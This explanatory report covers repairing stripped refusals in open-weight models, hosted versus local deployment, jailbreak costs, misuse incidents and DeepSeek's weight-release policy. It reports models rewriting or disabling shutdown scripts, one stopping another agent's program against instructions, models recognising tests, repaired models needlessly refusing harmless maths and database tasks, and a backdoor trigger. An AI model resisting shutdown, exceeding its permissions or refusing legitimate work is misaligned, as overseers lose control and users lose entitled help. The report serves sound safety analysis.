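Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, repaired models by editing their weights directly. They subtracted the weights of a copy without refusals from those of the original Llama 2 model, and added part of the difference to versions that had lost refusals through harmless fine-tuning:

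repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ × (original weights − weights without refusals)

Here γ is the strength of the repair, which was set to one half. The tests used 550 harmful questions on five fine-tuned versions of the model, for Chinese, Hindi, English, programming and mathematics. When fine-tuning had changed only a small set of added weights, the repair reduced the average share of harmful answers from 33.6% to 13.2%, and the models lost about 2.4% of their scores on their own tasks. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights, the share fell from 22.2% to 4.7%, and the loss was about 0.5%. The original model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the questions.

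The repair was less complete in other languages. On a Chinese translation of the questions, models from the first group still gave harmful answers 37.8% of the time, down from 55.1%. Bhardwaj's team did not measure needless refusals.

### Repairs with very few examples

Newer experiments restored refusals with far fewer examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models extra safety training, then weakened their refusals with harmless fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

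General ability mostly held steady during these repairs, but on a test of yes-or-no reading questions, one Llama model's score fell from 66.5% to 55.8% and one Qwen model's fell from 78.6% to 65.5%.

Guo and colleagues think repair is easy because the model still recognises harmful requests after it stops refusing them. When they made one Llama model begin every reply with an apology, without changing its weights, compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. In another, it fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%. An apology doesn't indicate which requests are harmful, so the models must have kept some of that knowledge. But the team did not check whether the apology also made the models refuse harmless requests.

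In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged three models by training them on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then repaired each model with a single example of a refusal, which an algorithm had picked from 256 candidates.

| Model | Compliance of the original | After harmful training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
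| Mistral, 7 billion | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

On a similar-sized Llama 2 model, the repair took about 0.02 hours on one chip, or around six cents at $3 an hour. The choice of example made a large difference. A general refusal to help bypass security checks lowered a damaged Llama 2 model's compliance from 95.2% to 0%, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%. The repaired Mistral model still answered one harmful request in six, because the original did not refuse reliably.

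Repairing models that had also been fine-tuned for useful tasks lowered their scores on database queries, mathematics and summaries by no more than 0.3 points. Those tests would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that refused some legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Adding more safety examples made the models only slightly safer and lowered their task scores.

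Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had less success in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They used 1,900 harmful questions to compare six ways of repairing deliberately altered Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models, and the repairs were often only partial. The most effective method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, noticeably reduced Llama's general ability. Some attempts to repair Gemma copies that had resisted the original tampering made them less safe, which is a good reason to test a model before trying to repair it.

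The training data may explain part of the difference. Zhang, Li and colleagues used public datasets in which the preferred answer is merely safer than the alternative, whereas the other study used a single example, which was an explicit refusal.

### Needless refusals

A repair can look perfect on harmful requests and still ruin the model. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) restored refusals in two stripped models that others had published, one based on Llama 3 and one on Qwen 2.5. They trained each on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The harmless requests were about 22,000 ordinary instructions in one version and 248 requests written to resemble the harmful ones in the other.

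The table shows the results for the Llama model.

| Test | Before the repair | Ordinary harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
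| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |

With ordinary harmless examples, the repaired model refused nearly every school mathematics problem. The Qwen model refused 30.4% of the mathematics problems and 74.1% of the database tasks.

Xue and colleagues argue that the models had learned to refuse the innocent parts of harmful requests, such as "can you help me", along with the harmful parts. To make the matched examples, they had an AI model remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Training on these examples mostly solved the problem for mathematics and databases, but the Llama model still refused more than half of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

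Another training method, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them, reduced that figure to 18%. But the model then complied with 25.3% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so small differences may not be real.

The figures of six cents and one example may therefore be a poor guide to what it would take to repair a stripped model found online. Zhang, He and colleagues repaired models that they had damaged themselves in a known way, and they did not run tests like those in the last row of the table.

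### An operator's checks

An operator should verify the model file, test the model before and after every change, add filters, and repeat the tests while the model is in use. Any of these steps can give false reassurance.

A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from its entire contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the operator can detect changes by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. A match shows that the files are identical, not that the model is safe. The comparison is useless if the operator copied the expected hash from the same page as an altered file. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as compressing the model or converting its format. The check should cover the template that formats conversations as well as the weights. The operator also needs to repeat it on the machines that serve customers, because a check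 at download would not have caught the swap at Prime Intellect.

Tests before and after a change should measure compliance with harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and ordinary ability. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models. An operator therefore can't conclude from frequent refusals that a model is safe. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of harmful ones, while a Qwen model scored below 1% on both.

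The two AI judges in that study largely agreed about needless refusals but often disagreed about harmful compliance. Changing the judge between two tests could therefore create an apparent improvement or hide a real decline. The operator should use the same judge and prompts in each test, and include prompts in the languages that customers use.

Small tests can also miss harmful behavior. If a model answers none of 100 harmful prompts, its true compliance rate on prompts of that kind could be nearly 3%, at the 95% confidence level, and it could be far higher on other kinds. Zhang, He and colleagues trained a Llama model to misbehave when a request contained a hidden trigger. The model complied with 12.4% of harmful requests without the trigger and 92.7% with it. Their one-example repair reduced both figures to zero, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't test for it directly.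 This is another reason to prefer the developer's file to a repaired copy from a stranger.

Filters can protect customers while the operator repairs the model, or if the model can't be repaired. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small safety network that runs beside a fine-tuned model and triggers a refusal when a request is harmful, without changing the model's weights. Its developers tailor the network to each model by measuring how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity. In tests on Qwen2 and Llama 3 models, the network cut the rate of harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% of its previous level on average.

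But a filter can hide the loss of refusals underneath it, so the operator should test the model both with and without the filter.

Tests of a deployed model need to cover every machine that runs it. Suppose 2 of a host's 20 machines are running a copy of the model with its refusals removed, and the host sends ten test prompts, each to a machine chosen at random. The chance of missing both machines is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Testing each machine directly ensures that none is missed, but with daily tests a fault can still remain for most of a day.

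Routine updates need the same tests, because restored refusals are no more permanent than the original ones. Guo and colleagues trained one Llama model on 10,000 extra safety examples, which reduced its compliance to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%. When they trained only a small set of added weights, compliance rose less, to 11% after 100 examples and 31.2% after 5,000, so updates of this kind still need testing.

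### Why restoration does not cancel out removal

Restoring refusals can take as few resources as removing them, but it is harder to do well. Removal mainly aims to make the model answer, while restoration has to make it refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, including those that sound alarming.

Restoration also affects only one copy at a time. In this invented example, 1,000 people download a model and some of them alter it.

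| Event | Copies with refusals | Copies without |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people download the original | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ten of them remove the refusals | 990 | 10 |
| One of the ten publishes the result, and 500 new people download it | 990 | 510 |
| 100 of the 500 restore the refusals | 1,090 | 410 |
| One of the 100 fine-tunes the repaired copy and loses them again | 1,089 | 411 |

A single publication added 500 copies without refusals, but restoring refusals to 100 of them took 100 separate repairs. The other 410 holders may prefer their copies without refusals.

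Repeated rounds of removal and restoration don't give defenders the advantage either. Zhang, Li and colleagues removed and restored a Llama model's refusals five times. Removal became less effective with each round, but so did restoration, and the model gradually lost general ability. Someone who wants a model without refusals can avoid that decline by keeping an earlier copy.

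## Choosing between a hosted model and a local one

A company can use DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, in four ways. It can send requests to DeepSeek's own service or to another company that hosts the model, or it can run the weights itself on machines it rents or owns. The weights may be identical in all four cases, but the choice affects who can filter requests, read them afterwards, change the model or switch it off.

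### Who controls what

| Who controls | Developer's own service | Third-party host | Private cloud | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Host, which has its own copy | Customer, on rented machines | User |
| Filters | Developer | Host | Customer | User |
| Logs of requests | Developer | Host, which may keep none | Customer, though the cloud company has account records | User |
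| Updates | Developer, often without asking | Host | Customer | User |
| Withdrawal | Developer, for every customer | Host, for its own customers | Customer, or the cloud company by closing the account | User alone |

"Private cloud" here means that a customer runs an open-weight model on rented machines. Cloud companies also sell access to closed models inside a customer's own account, sometimes under similar names. The customer normally doesn't receive the weights of those models, so that arrangement is closer to the first two columns.

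Many people use open-weight models through a hosting service and never download them. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in the week after its October release on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hosted models. The host's choices matter more to these users than public access to the weights.

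A third-party host might not apply the same safeguards or privacy terms as the model's developer. For example, NVIDIA offers a trial of V4 Pro under its own terms of service and states on its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page that another company developed the model. Customers who have read about DeepSeek's filters still have to ask the host which filters it runs.

### What guardrails added to V4 Pro

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, measured how much V4 Pro's behaviour depends on safeguards outside the weights, which it calls guardrails. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with and without them. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but it agreed the fee with Concordia in advance and had no say in the tests or the findings.

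Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro consisted of 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model could do, 13 measured how it behaved, and seven measured how well it withstood attacks. The evaluations covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia also compared the results with those of V4 Pro's April version, two other Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

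When Concordia adapted its prompts to get past V4 Pro's refusals, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its resistance in every subject, by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If Concordia measured the falls without guardrails, the guardrails made up for at least about 70% of the fall in biology, but less than half in the subject with the smallest gain.

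Another test put the model in a work environment containing a script that would switch it off when it finished its task. V4 Pro rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which the model changed the script to print a message that it had suppressed the shutdown, then carried on working.

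#### Limits of the test

The results compare V4 Pro with and without guardrails. Concordia worked only through an interface and could not change the weights, so both versions kept their trained refusals. Someone who also stripped those refusals would have a model less safe than either. The difference of 18.2 to 47.3 points therefore measures what an honest local user gives up, and it probably understates the difference for a malicious one.

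Working through an interface also makes it hard to tell which protection produced the improvement. A company that runs V4 Pro locally can add its own filter, but it can't assume the filter will perform as well as the one in the test.

The shutdown results are also harder to interpret because V4 Pro often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. According to Faisal, 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs showed signs of this. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat getting around the script as part of a puzzle. Either could distort the 40% figure, and the gap between 40% and 12% could also be wrong if guardrails changed how often the model recognised the test. Concordia's public summary gives the two rates without the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error from it.

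A separate test of V4.1 Flash suggests that simple instructions can also have a large effect. Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public interface in October, with no funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne reported that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun suspected that the model often recognised that it was being tested.

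An operator can give a local model the same instruction for free, but instructions aren't reliable on their own. In one of Fangcun's long-running tasks, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory after being told to leave that program alone. It is safer to run the model under an account without permission to edit the shutdown script or stop other programs. The operator controls those permissions on a local machine, and they work whatever the model tries to do.

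Guardrails can help prevent accidents and deliberate misuse. An operator who wants to prevent accidents can install filters and restrict permissions on any machine. Stopping a user who wants a harmful answer requires someone other than that user, such as a host, to control the filter. If V4 Pro runs locally, the operator is responsible for preventing accidents, and guardrails cannot stop an operator who misuses the model.

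### How well hosted safeguards work

Users can't switch off a hosted model's safeguards, but they can sometimes get around them, and some developers make this much harder than others. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading hosted models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that gets harmful answers to more than three-quarters of the requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

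*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no such technique for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes.

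At the bottom of that range, breaking a hosted model's safeguards costs little more than removing refusals from an open-weight model. In 2024, removing them from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model cost less than $2.50 in computing. Whether a model is hosted is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how hard it is to misuse.

FAR.AI's prices assume an attacker who uses its tools and makes little effort. An expert who learned from each attempt could find many more weaknesses, about ten times as many in some models. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the two models that resisted might have failed a harder test.

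*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports Anthropic's results for its newer filter system. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, counting both correct and mistaken refusals. It used one-fortieth of the computing of the company's baseline filter, which matters because a host has to run the filter on every conversation. However, these results come from the filter's developer, and an attack can do harm without answering all eight questions.

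The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the expert time needed to find one for biology rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Strong filters can greatly increase the work an attack takes, though they have not made attacks impossible.

#### Misuse that got through

Attackers have used hosted models to do serious damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to help attack governments, military organisations and drone makers. Anthropic identified more than 20 intended or actual targets. The group also broke into a North African government technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

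Biological misuse was subtler. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that users in five cases evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic's systems blocked one request for help with a grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily. The company says it has since tightened limits on such research in its latest models.

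None of the cyberattacks or biological cases involved Fable or Mythos, the Anthropic models with the strongest safeguards. That is encouraging, but Anthropic could report only what it detected, and Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

Such reports can also make hosted models look worse than local ones. Anthropic could describe the espionage group's methods because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's machines. If the group had used a local copy of an open-weight model, no AI company would have had a record of the requests, so the number of known cases doesn't show which kind of model criminals use more.

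### What patching and withdrawal add

A host can close an account, repair a filter or withdraw a model after something goes wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded. The number of bans is a poor measure of danger because it covers all kinds of violations, including the use of Claude from unsupported regions. But the figures do show the scale on which a host can act, and that tens of thousands of people lost access by mistake.

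These powers are slow compared with some attacks. In the operations that Anthropic disrupted, one criminal group broke into a software company and began copying data in bulk within hours. Another used a stolen access key, a password-like code for a company's AI account, for about three weeks. Banning the attackers did not help the people whose data they had already taken.

The advantage of a hosted model is that once the host understands an attack technique, it can block it for all users at once, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's filters in June. A $58 attack on Grok 4.5 works only until xAI fixes the weakness, and FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type with an existing defence. By contrast, a copy of V4 Pro with its refusals removed will work just as well next year, and the person using it has no reason to install a patch.

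This difference holds only if the host watches for problems and wants to fix them. A host with weak filters, no monitoring and no interest in improving either gives users much the same freedom as a local model, without the expense of running one.

### Hosts that sell stripped models

Some hosts offer that freedom deliberately. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto start-up that sells access to a stripped version of Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3. The start-up released it about a month after Z.AI published the original, and advertises it for offensive cybersecurity and testing AI agents.

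Some hosted services offer models that answer requests Claude or ChatGPT would decline. Customers need no technical skill or powerful hardware, because the model runs on someone else's machines. Part of the demand is legitimate. When Anthropic released Fable 5, many customers complained that it blocked harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, and a security team with deadlines may prefer a service that never blocks such questions.

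A spokesperson for the start-up told Gizmodo that its models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. So a host can restrict even a stripped model, and it could also check its customers' identities, keep logs and close accounts. These measures are business decisions unless a law requires them. Customers can also get a stripped model without wanting one, as Prime Intellect's customers did for two days in November.

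A buyer should judge a host by its safeguards, who has tested them and how quickly the host repairs them. The buyer can't infer any of this just from knowing that the model runs in a data centre.

### Reasons to run a model locally

Privacy is often the strongest reason to choose a local model. Under the policy for its online chatbot, DeepSeek collects prompts and uploaded files, stores personal data in China and may disclose it to the Chinese authorities, according to a Guardian report summarised in *Why nations need to be wary of China's cheap AI* (2026). Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, told the newspaper it was reasonable to assume that the Chinese state could see what users type. None of this applies to someone who downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on a machine with no outside connection.

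Hosted models raise privacy concerns outside China too. To monitor for misuse, a host has to inspect what its users write and sometimes store it, as Anthropic does for 30 days with its most capable models. A hospital or a lawyer may be unable to accept that, even if the host has good intentions. A host that keeps no logs solves this problem but loses much of its ability to detect misuse.

Which option is cheaper depends mainly on how much the customer uses the model. Suppose a company rents eight data-centre chips at $3 an hour each. It pays about $17,500 a month, whether or not anyone uses them. If a hosted service charged $1 per million tokens, a price chosen for illustration, renting would be cheaper only if the company processed more than 17.5 billion tokens a month and the rented machines could handle that volume. An office of 200 people who each used a million tokens a day would process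 4.4 billion tokens over 22 working days and pay $4,400 for the hosted service.

A business that runs AI agents day and night could easily pass the break-even point. So could someone who needs only a small model, since the smaller gpt-oss runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which they may already own. Neither calculation includes the cost of staff who can run the model safely, which means maintaining it, testing it and responding to problems. A small company may underestimate that cost.

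Legal control is related to privacy but broader. A company that runs its own model can decide which country its data stays in, how long to keep records and who can read them. It doesn't have to accept a host's changing terms of use, or explain to a regulator why a foreign supplier holds its clients' files. But it also takes on responsibilities that a host would otherwise share, including deciding what the model should refuse.

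Continued access has become a more pressing concern in 2026. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June because of a US export order. In October, China proposed new export controls that raised fears about access to Chinese models, on which many start-ups and research institutions now depend. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off access, but was not doing so. Such controls would not affect copies companies had already downloaded.

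A local copy also stays the same until its owner changes it, which matters to a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment or a manufacturer that has to certify a product. But its faults remain too. If DeepSeek finds a weakness in V4 Pro and publishes a better version, local users have to notice, download, test and install it.

For an organisation with good technical staff and confidential data, these reasons can easily outweigh the loss of a host's safeguards, because its staff can replace many of them. Concordia AI found V4 Pro about as safe as comparable open-weight models, or safer, when its guardrails were on. An operator who adds filters, limits the model's permissions and tests the result has a reasonable chance of getting some of the same benefit. The case for a local model is weaker for a small business that wants to offer a public chatbot and has nobody to maintain it. Strangers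 will try to misuse the chatbot, and a host with strong filters is likely to stop more of them than the business would.

### Does size protect a model?

Few people could run Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, at home. If its weights were compressed as tightly as those of gpt-oss-120b, they would need about 1.6 TB of memory. That would fill 20 data-centre chips with 80 GB each, leaving almost no memory for the conversation.

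Renting three machines with eight such chips each would cost $72 an hour at $3 per chip, or $576 for an eight-hour day. A user willing to accept much slower answers could also keep the weights in ordinary server memory, which is cheaper. These sums would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal business, and they are trivial for a state.

Removing the refusals would add relatively little to the cost, and only one person would have to pay for it, since the modified model can be shared. The computing for a fine-tuning test of Kimi K2.5 cost less than $500. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters, so a similar job might cost up to about $1,400 if the cost rose in proportion to size.

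A host that offers a stripped version of a very large model as a service removes the remaining obstacle, the model's size, for its customers. The three machines would cost about $52,600 to rent for a month, or about $53 per user if 1,000 light users shared them. The Palo Alto start-up already works this way with GLM-5.3.

Large models can still be misused in fewer places than small ones. A model that needs 24 data-centre chips will usually run in a data centre whose owner knows who is paying, whereas one that fits on a laptop can run unnoticed at home. Cloud companies can therefore intervene if they know or ask what their customers are running. But this protection shrinks as chips improve and developers make smaller models more capable. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July, it outperformed every other open-weight model they compared. A much smaller model with the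 same skills would permanently remove the barrier that size now provides.

### Between hosted and local

Engineers have proposed several ways to let customers run a model near their data without giving them a complete, usable copy of the weights. Each gives up some benefits of a local model so that the developer keeps some control.

#### Split inference

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, which can be split between two computers. The customer's machine might run the first few layers and send the resulting numbers to the host, which runs the rest and returns the answer. The host keeps part of the weights and can refuse service, close accounts or monitor use. Anthropic's newer filters include small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity, and a host could try this on the numbers it receives.

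This offers less privacy than it seems to, because the host may be able to reconstruct much of the original text from the numbers that the customer's machine sends. The customer also needs a connection fast enough to exchange data with the host for every new token, and loses the model if the host closes down.

The host's control is also imperfect. A customer can retrain the layers on their own machine to make the host's layers less likely to refuse. If the host keeps only a small part of the model, the customer can collect examples of what that part does and train a replacement. Keeping a large part makes this harder, but then the arrangement differs little from ordinary hosting.

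#### Hardware locking and encrypted models

A developer can encrypt the weights so that only an approved chip can decrypt them. Before the developer releases the key, the chip sends a signed statement of which software it is running. The developer can require that software to include a filter, so that only machines running the filter receive the key. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip.

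Running a model inside a protected area of the machine comes closest to keeping a safeguard in place when the machine's owner wants to remove it. It could also improve privacy, because the protected area can hide a customer's requests from the company that owns the machine. A bank, for example, could run a closed model in its own building while the developer kept the power to let the licence expire.

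A chip's protected area is harder to secure when the attacker has the machine. Chip makers design these areas mainly to keep out hostile software, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from them by tampering with the surrounding hardware. A hosted model's machines are physically guarded, but a customer can work on a locked chip in private for months. Someone who extracts the decrypted weights once can publish them, and anybody can then run them on ordinary chips without a filter.

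Encryption without special hardware doesn't solve this. Encrypting a model's weights protects them in storage and in transit, but ordinary chips need the decrypted weights to calculate an answer. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation directly on encrypted numbers, can in principle hide a user's request from the host, or a developer's weights from the user, but the extra computing has made it impractical for large language models.

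Hardware locks suit a developer supplying a few hundred known customers who have something to lose if they break their contract. They are a poor basis for releasing a dangerous model publicly. They also remove much of what people want from open weights, since customers can't freely inspect a locked model, modify it, or count on using it after the developer withdraws the key.

### If someone steals the weights

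A closed model's safeguards depend on keeping its weights secret, because they all rely on users having to go through the host. A thief with the weights could avoid the filters and account checks, and could remove the refusals as easily as from an open-weight model of the same size. If the thief published the weights, the developer would face the problem that Casper and colleagues describe for open releases, and could not recall the copies.

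Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft as of December 2025, but criminals already steal files that large. In one case in Anthropic's misuse report, a group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. A 1.6 TB model would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, copying the model would take about 15 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. This limit protects large models better than small ones because they take longer to copy.

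Developers can also restrict which employees can access the weights, keep the files encrypted and store them in fewer places. Storing them in fewer places is commercially difficult because customers want closed models to be available through several cloud companies and in many countries. Each additional site has staff and software that an attacker could target. Anyone who can replace a file on a host's machines, as the intruder at Prime Intellect did, may well be able to copy one.

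Stealing access to a model does much less lasting damage than stealing its weights. The attackers who used a stolen key for three weeks depended on Claude's host throughout, and the host could cut them off. A rival company can also copy some of a closed model's abilities, without its filters, by sending it large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and the host can detect and block the questions while the copying is under way. Once the weights are stolen, the developer can no longer cut off users or block their questions.

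## Deciding whether to release the weights

DeepSeek and Meta, two of the best-known publishers of open-weight models, have written rules for deciding which models to release. DeepSeek's are newer and treat weights separately from hosted access. In a 12-page summary published on December 3, 2026, the company promised to keep releasing weights but described cases in which it would withhold them.

On December 4, the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that DeepSeek had already removed the summary from its website. Guancha worked from copies that readers had saved and gave no reason for the removal. It is therefore uncertain whether DeepSeek will apply these rules to its next model.

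### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek approves hosted service and weights separately, so clearing a model for one does not clear it for the other, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. In both cases the company looks at four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological harm
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large numbers of people or important decision-makers
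- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably guide, change or shut down the model

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵 [Zhao], 2026) reports that DeepSeek's evaluators must determine, in each area, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available for this kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Evidence that a model lacks the inclination is much less reassuring if the model can be downloaded, because anyone with the weights can train the inclination into it.

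The evaluators then compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models, and assign it a tier in each area.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted ones | A "red-line analysis", protective measures, a decision on whether to release in stages, and committee approval |
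| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing that the remaining risk is below the red line by a margin recorded internally |

Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish must also go through tests with the filters of the hosted service switched off.

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. Guancha reports that the company has five, based on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines each line by where the model runs, who poses the threat and which abilities would make the harm possible. According to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技 [Ifeng Tech], 2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is too high.

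The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to (刘 [Liu], 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

### Taking a model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scored it out of 100 in each area. The numbers below are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | Tier |
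|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 48 | 55 | 78 | L1 |
| Cyberattack | 63 | 58 | 80 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 54 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 37 | 41 | 60 | L1 |

The new model averages 49.5, compared with 52 for the strongest open-weight model. An overall ranking would therefore have put it in L1, even though it is the best downloadable model for hacking. DeepSeek avoids this mistake by setting the tier for each area separately.

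DeepSeek might well approve the model for its hosted service, where it can count its filters, its monitoring and its power to close accounts as safeguards. It can count none of these when deciding whether to release the weights, so a better filter would not help. 程 (Cheng, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that at L2 the company gives priority to measures that still work after release. Reducing the model's hacking ability, as Moonshot said it had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro, might help if users could not easily train the ability back in.

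The red-line analysis covers only cyberattack, since the model is L1 in every other area. Say the analysts find that the model could help an amateur break into a small company's network, but could not get into a well-defended one. The committee has to decide whether this is too close to the red line. It could approve the release of the weights, or keep the model on the hosted service while the analysts learn more. It could also ask for a version that is worse at hacking, in which case the tests would start again.

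If another company publishes a model before the committee meets, and that model scores 65 for cyberattack, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 in that area too. It then no longer needs the red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

### Weak points in the policy

Switching off the filters doesn't remove the model's refusals. *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (Cheng, Zhao and TechNode, 2026) describes a test that leaves out the hosted service's protections, but doesn't mention testing a copy with its refusals removed or with extra training in a dangerous subject. A model could be placed in L1 because it refused the questions that should have put it in a higher tier, just as gpt-oss refused OpenAI's questions about biological threats. This would be the easiest gap in the policy to close, because DeepSeek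 has the weights and removing refusals is cheap.

DeepSeek has a different problem when it tests other companies' hosted models, because those companies' filters may lower the scores. This error makes DeepSeek more cautious, since its own model reaches L3 more easily when the leading hosted models score lower.

#### A baseline that moves

Publishing an L1 model doesn't raise the baseline, because a stronger open-weight model already exists. The baseline rises when DeepSeek publishes an L2 or L3 model, or when any other developer, however careless, publishes an open-weight model stronger than any before it. In the government tests of Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in June scored 24% on the browser test and Kimi K3 scored 32%. A model scoring 28% would have gone from L2 to L1 when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

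The upper threshold also moves over time. Open-weight models have been less than a year behind hosted ones, so a model that DeepSeek judges too capable to publish today might need only the ordinary assessment in a year or so.

Red lines are meant to be fixed, and Cheng reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must include a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. But L1 models don't go through the red-line analysis. If a careless developer published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could treat a slightly weaker model as routine and skip the analysis, even if that model also crossed the line.

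Such a release might add little risk if the two models were otherwise alike, but they may need different amounts of hardware, which test scores don't measure. A small model that is slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3 would be L1 in that area, yet it could run on a laptop, while Kimi K3 needs about 24 data-centre chips. DeepSeek could fix this by applying the red lines to every model, or by comparing each new model only with others that are as easy to run, though either would require more testing.

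#### Judgement and secrecy

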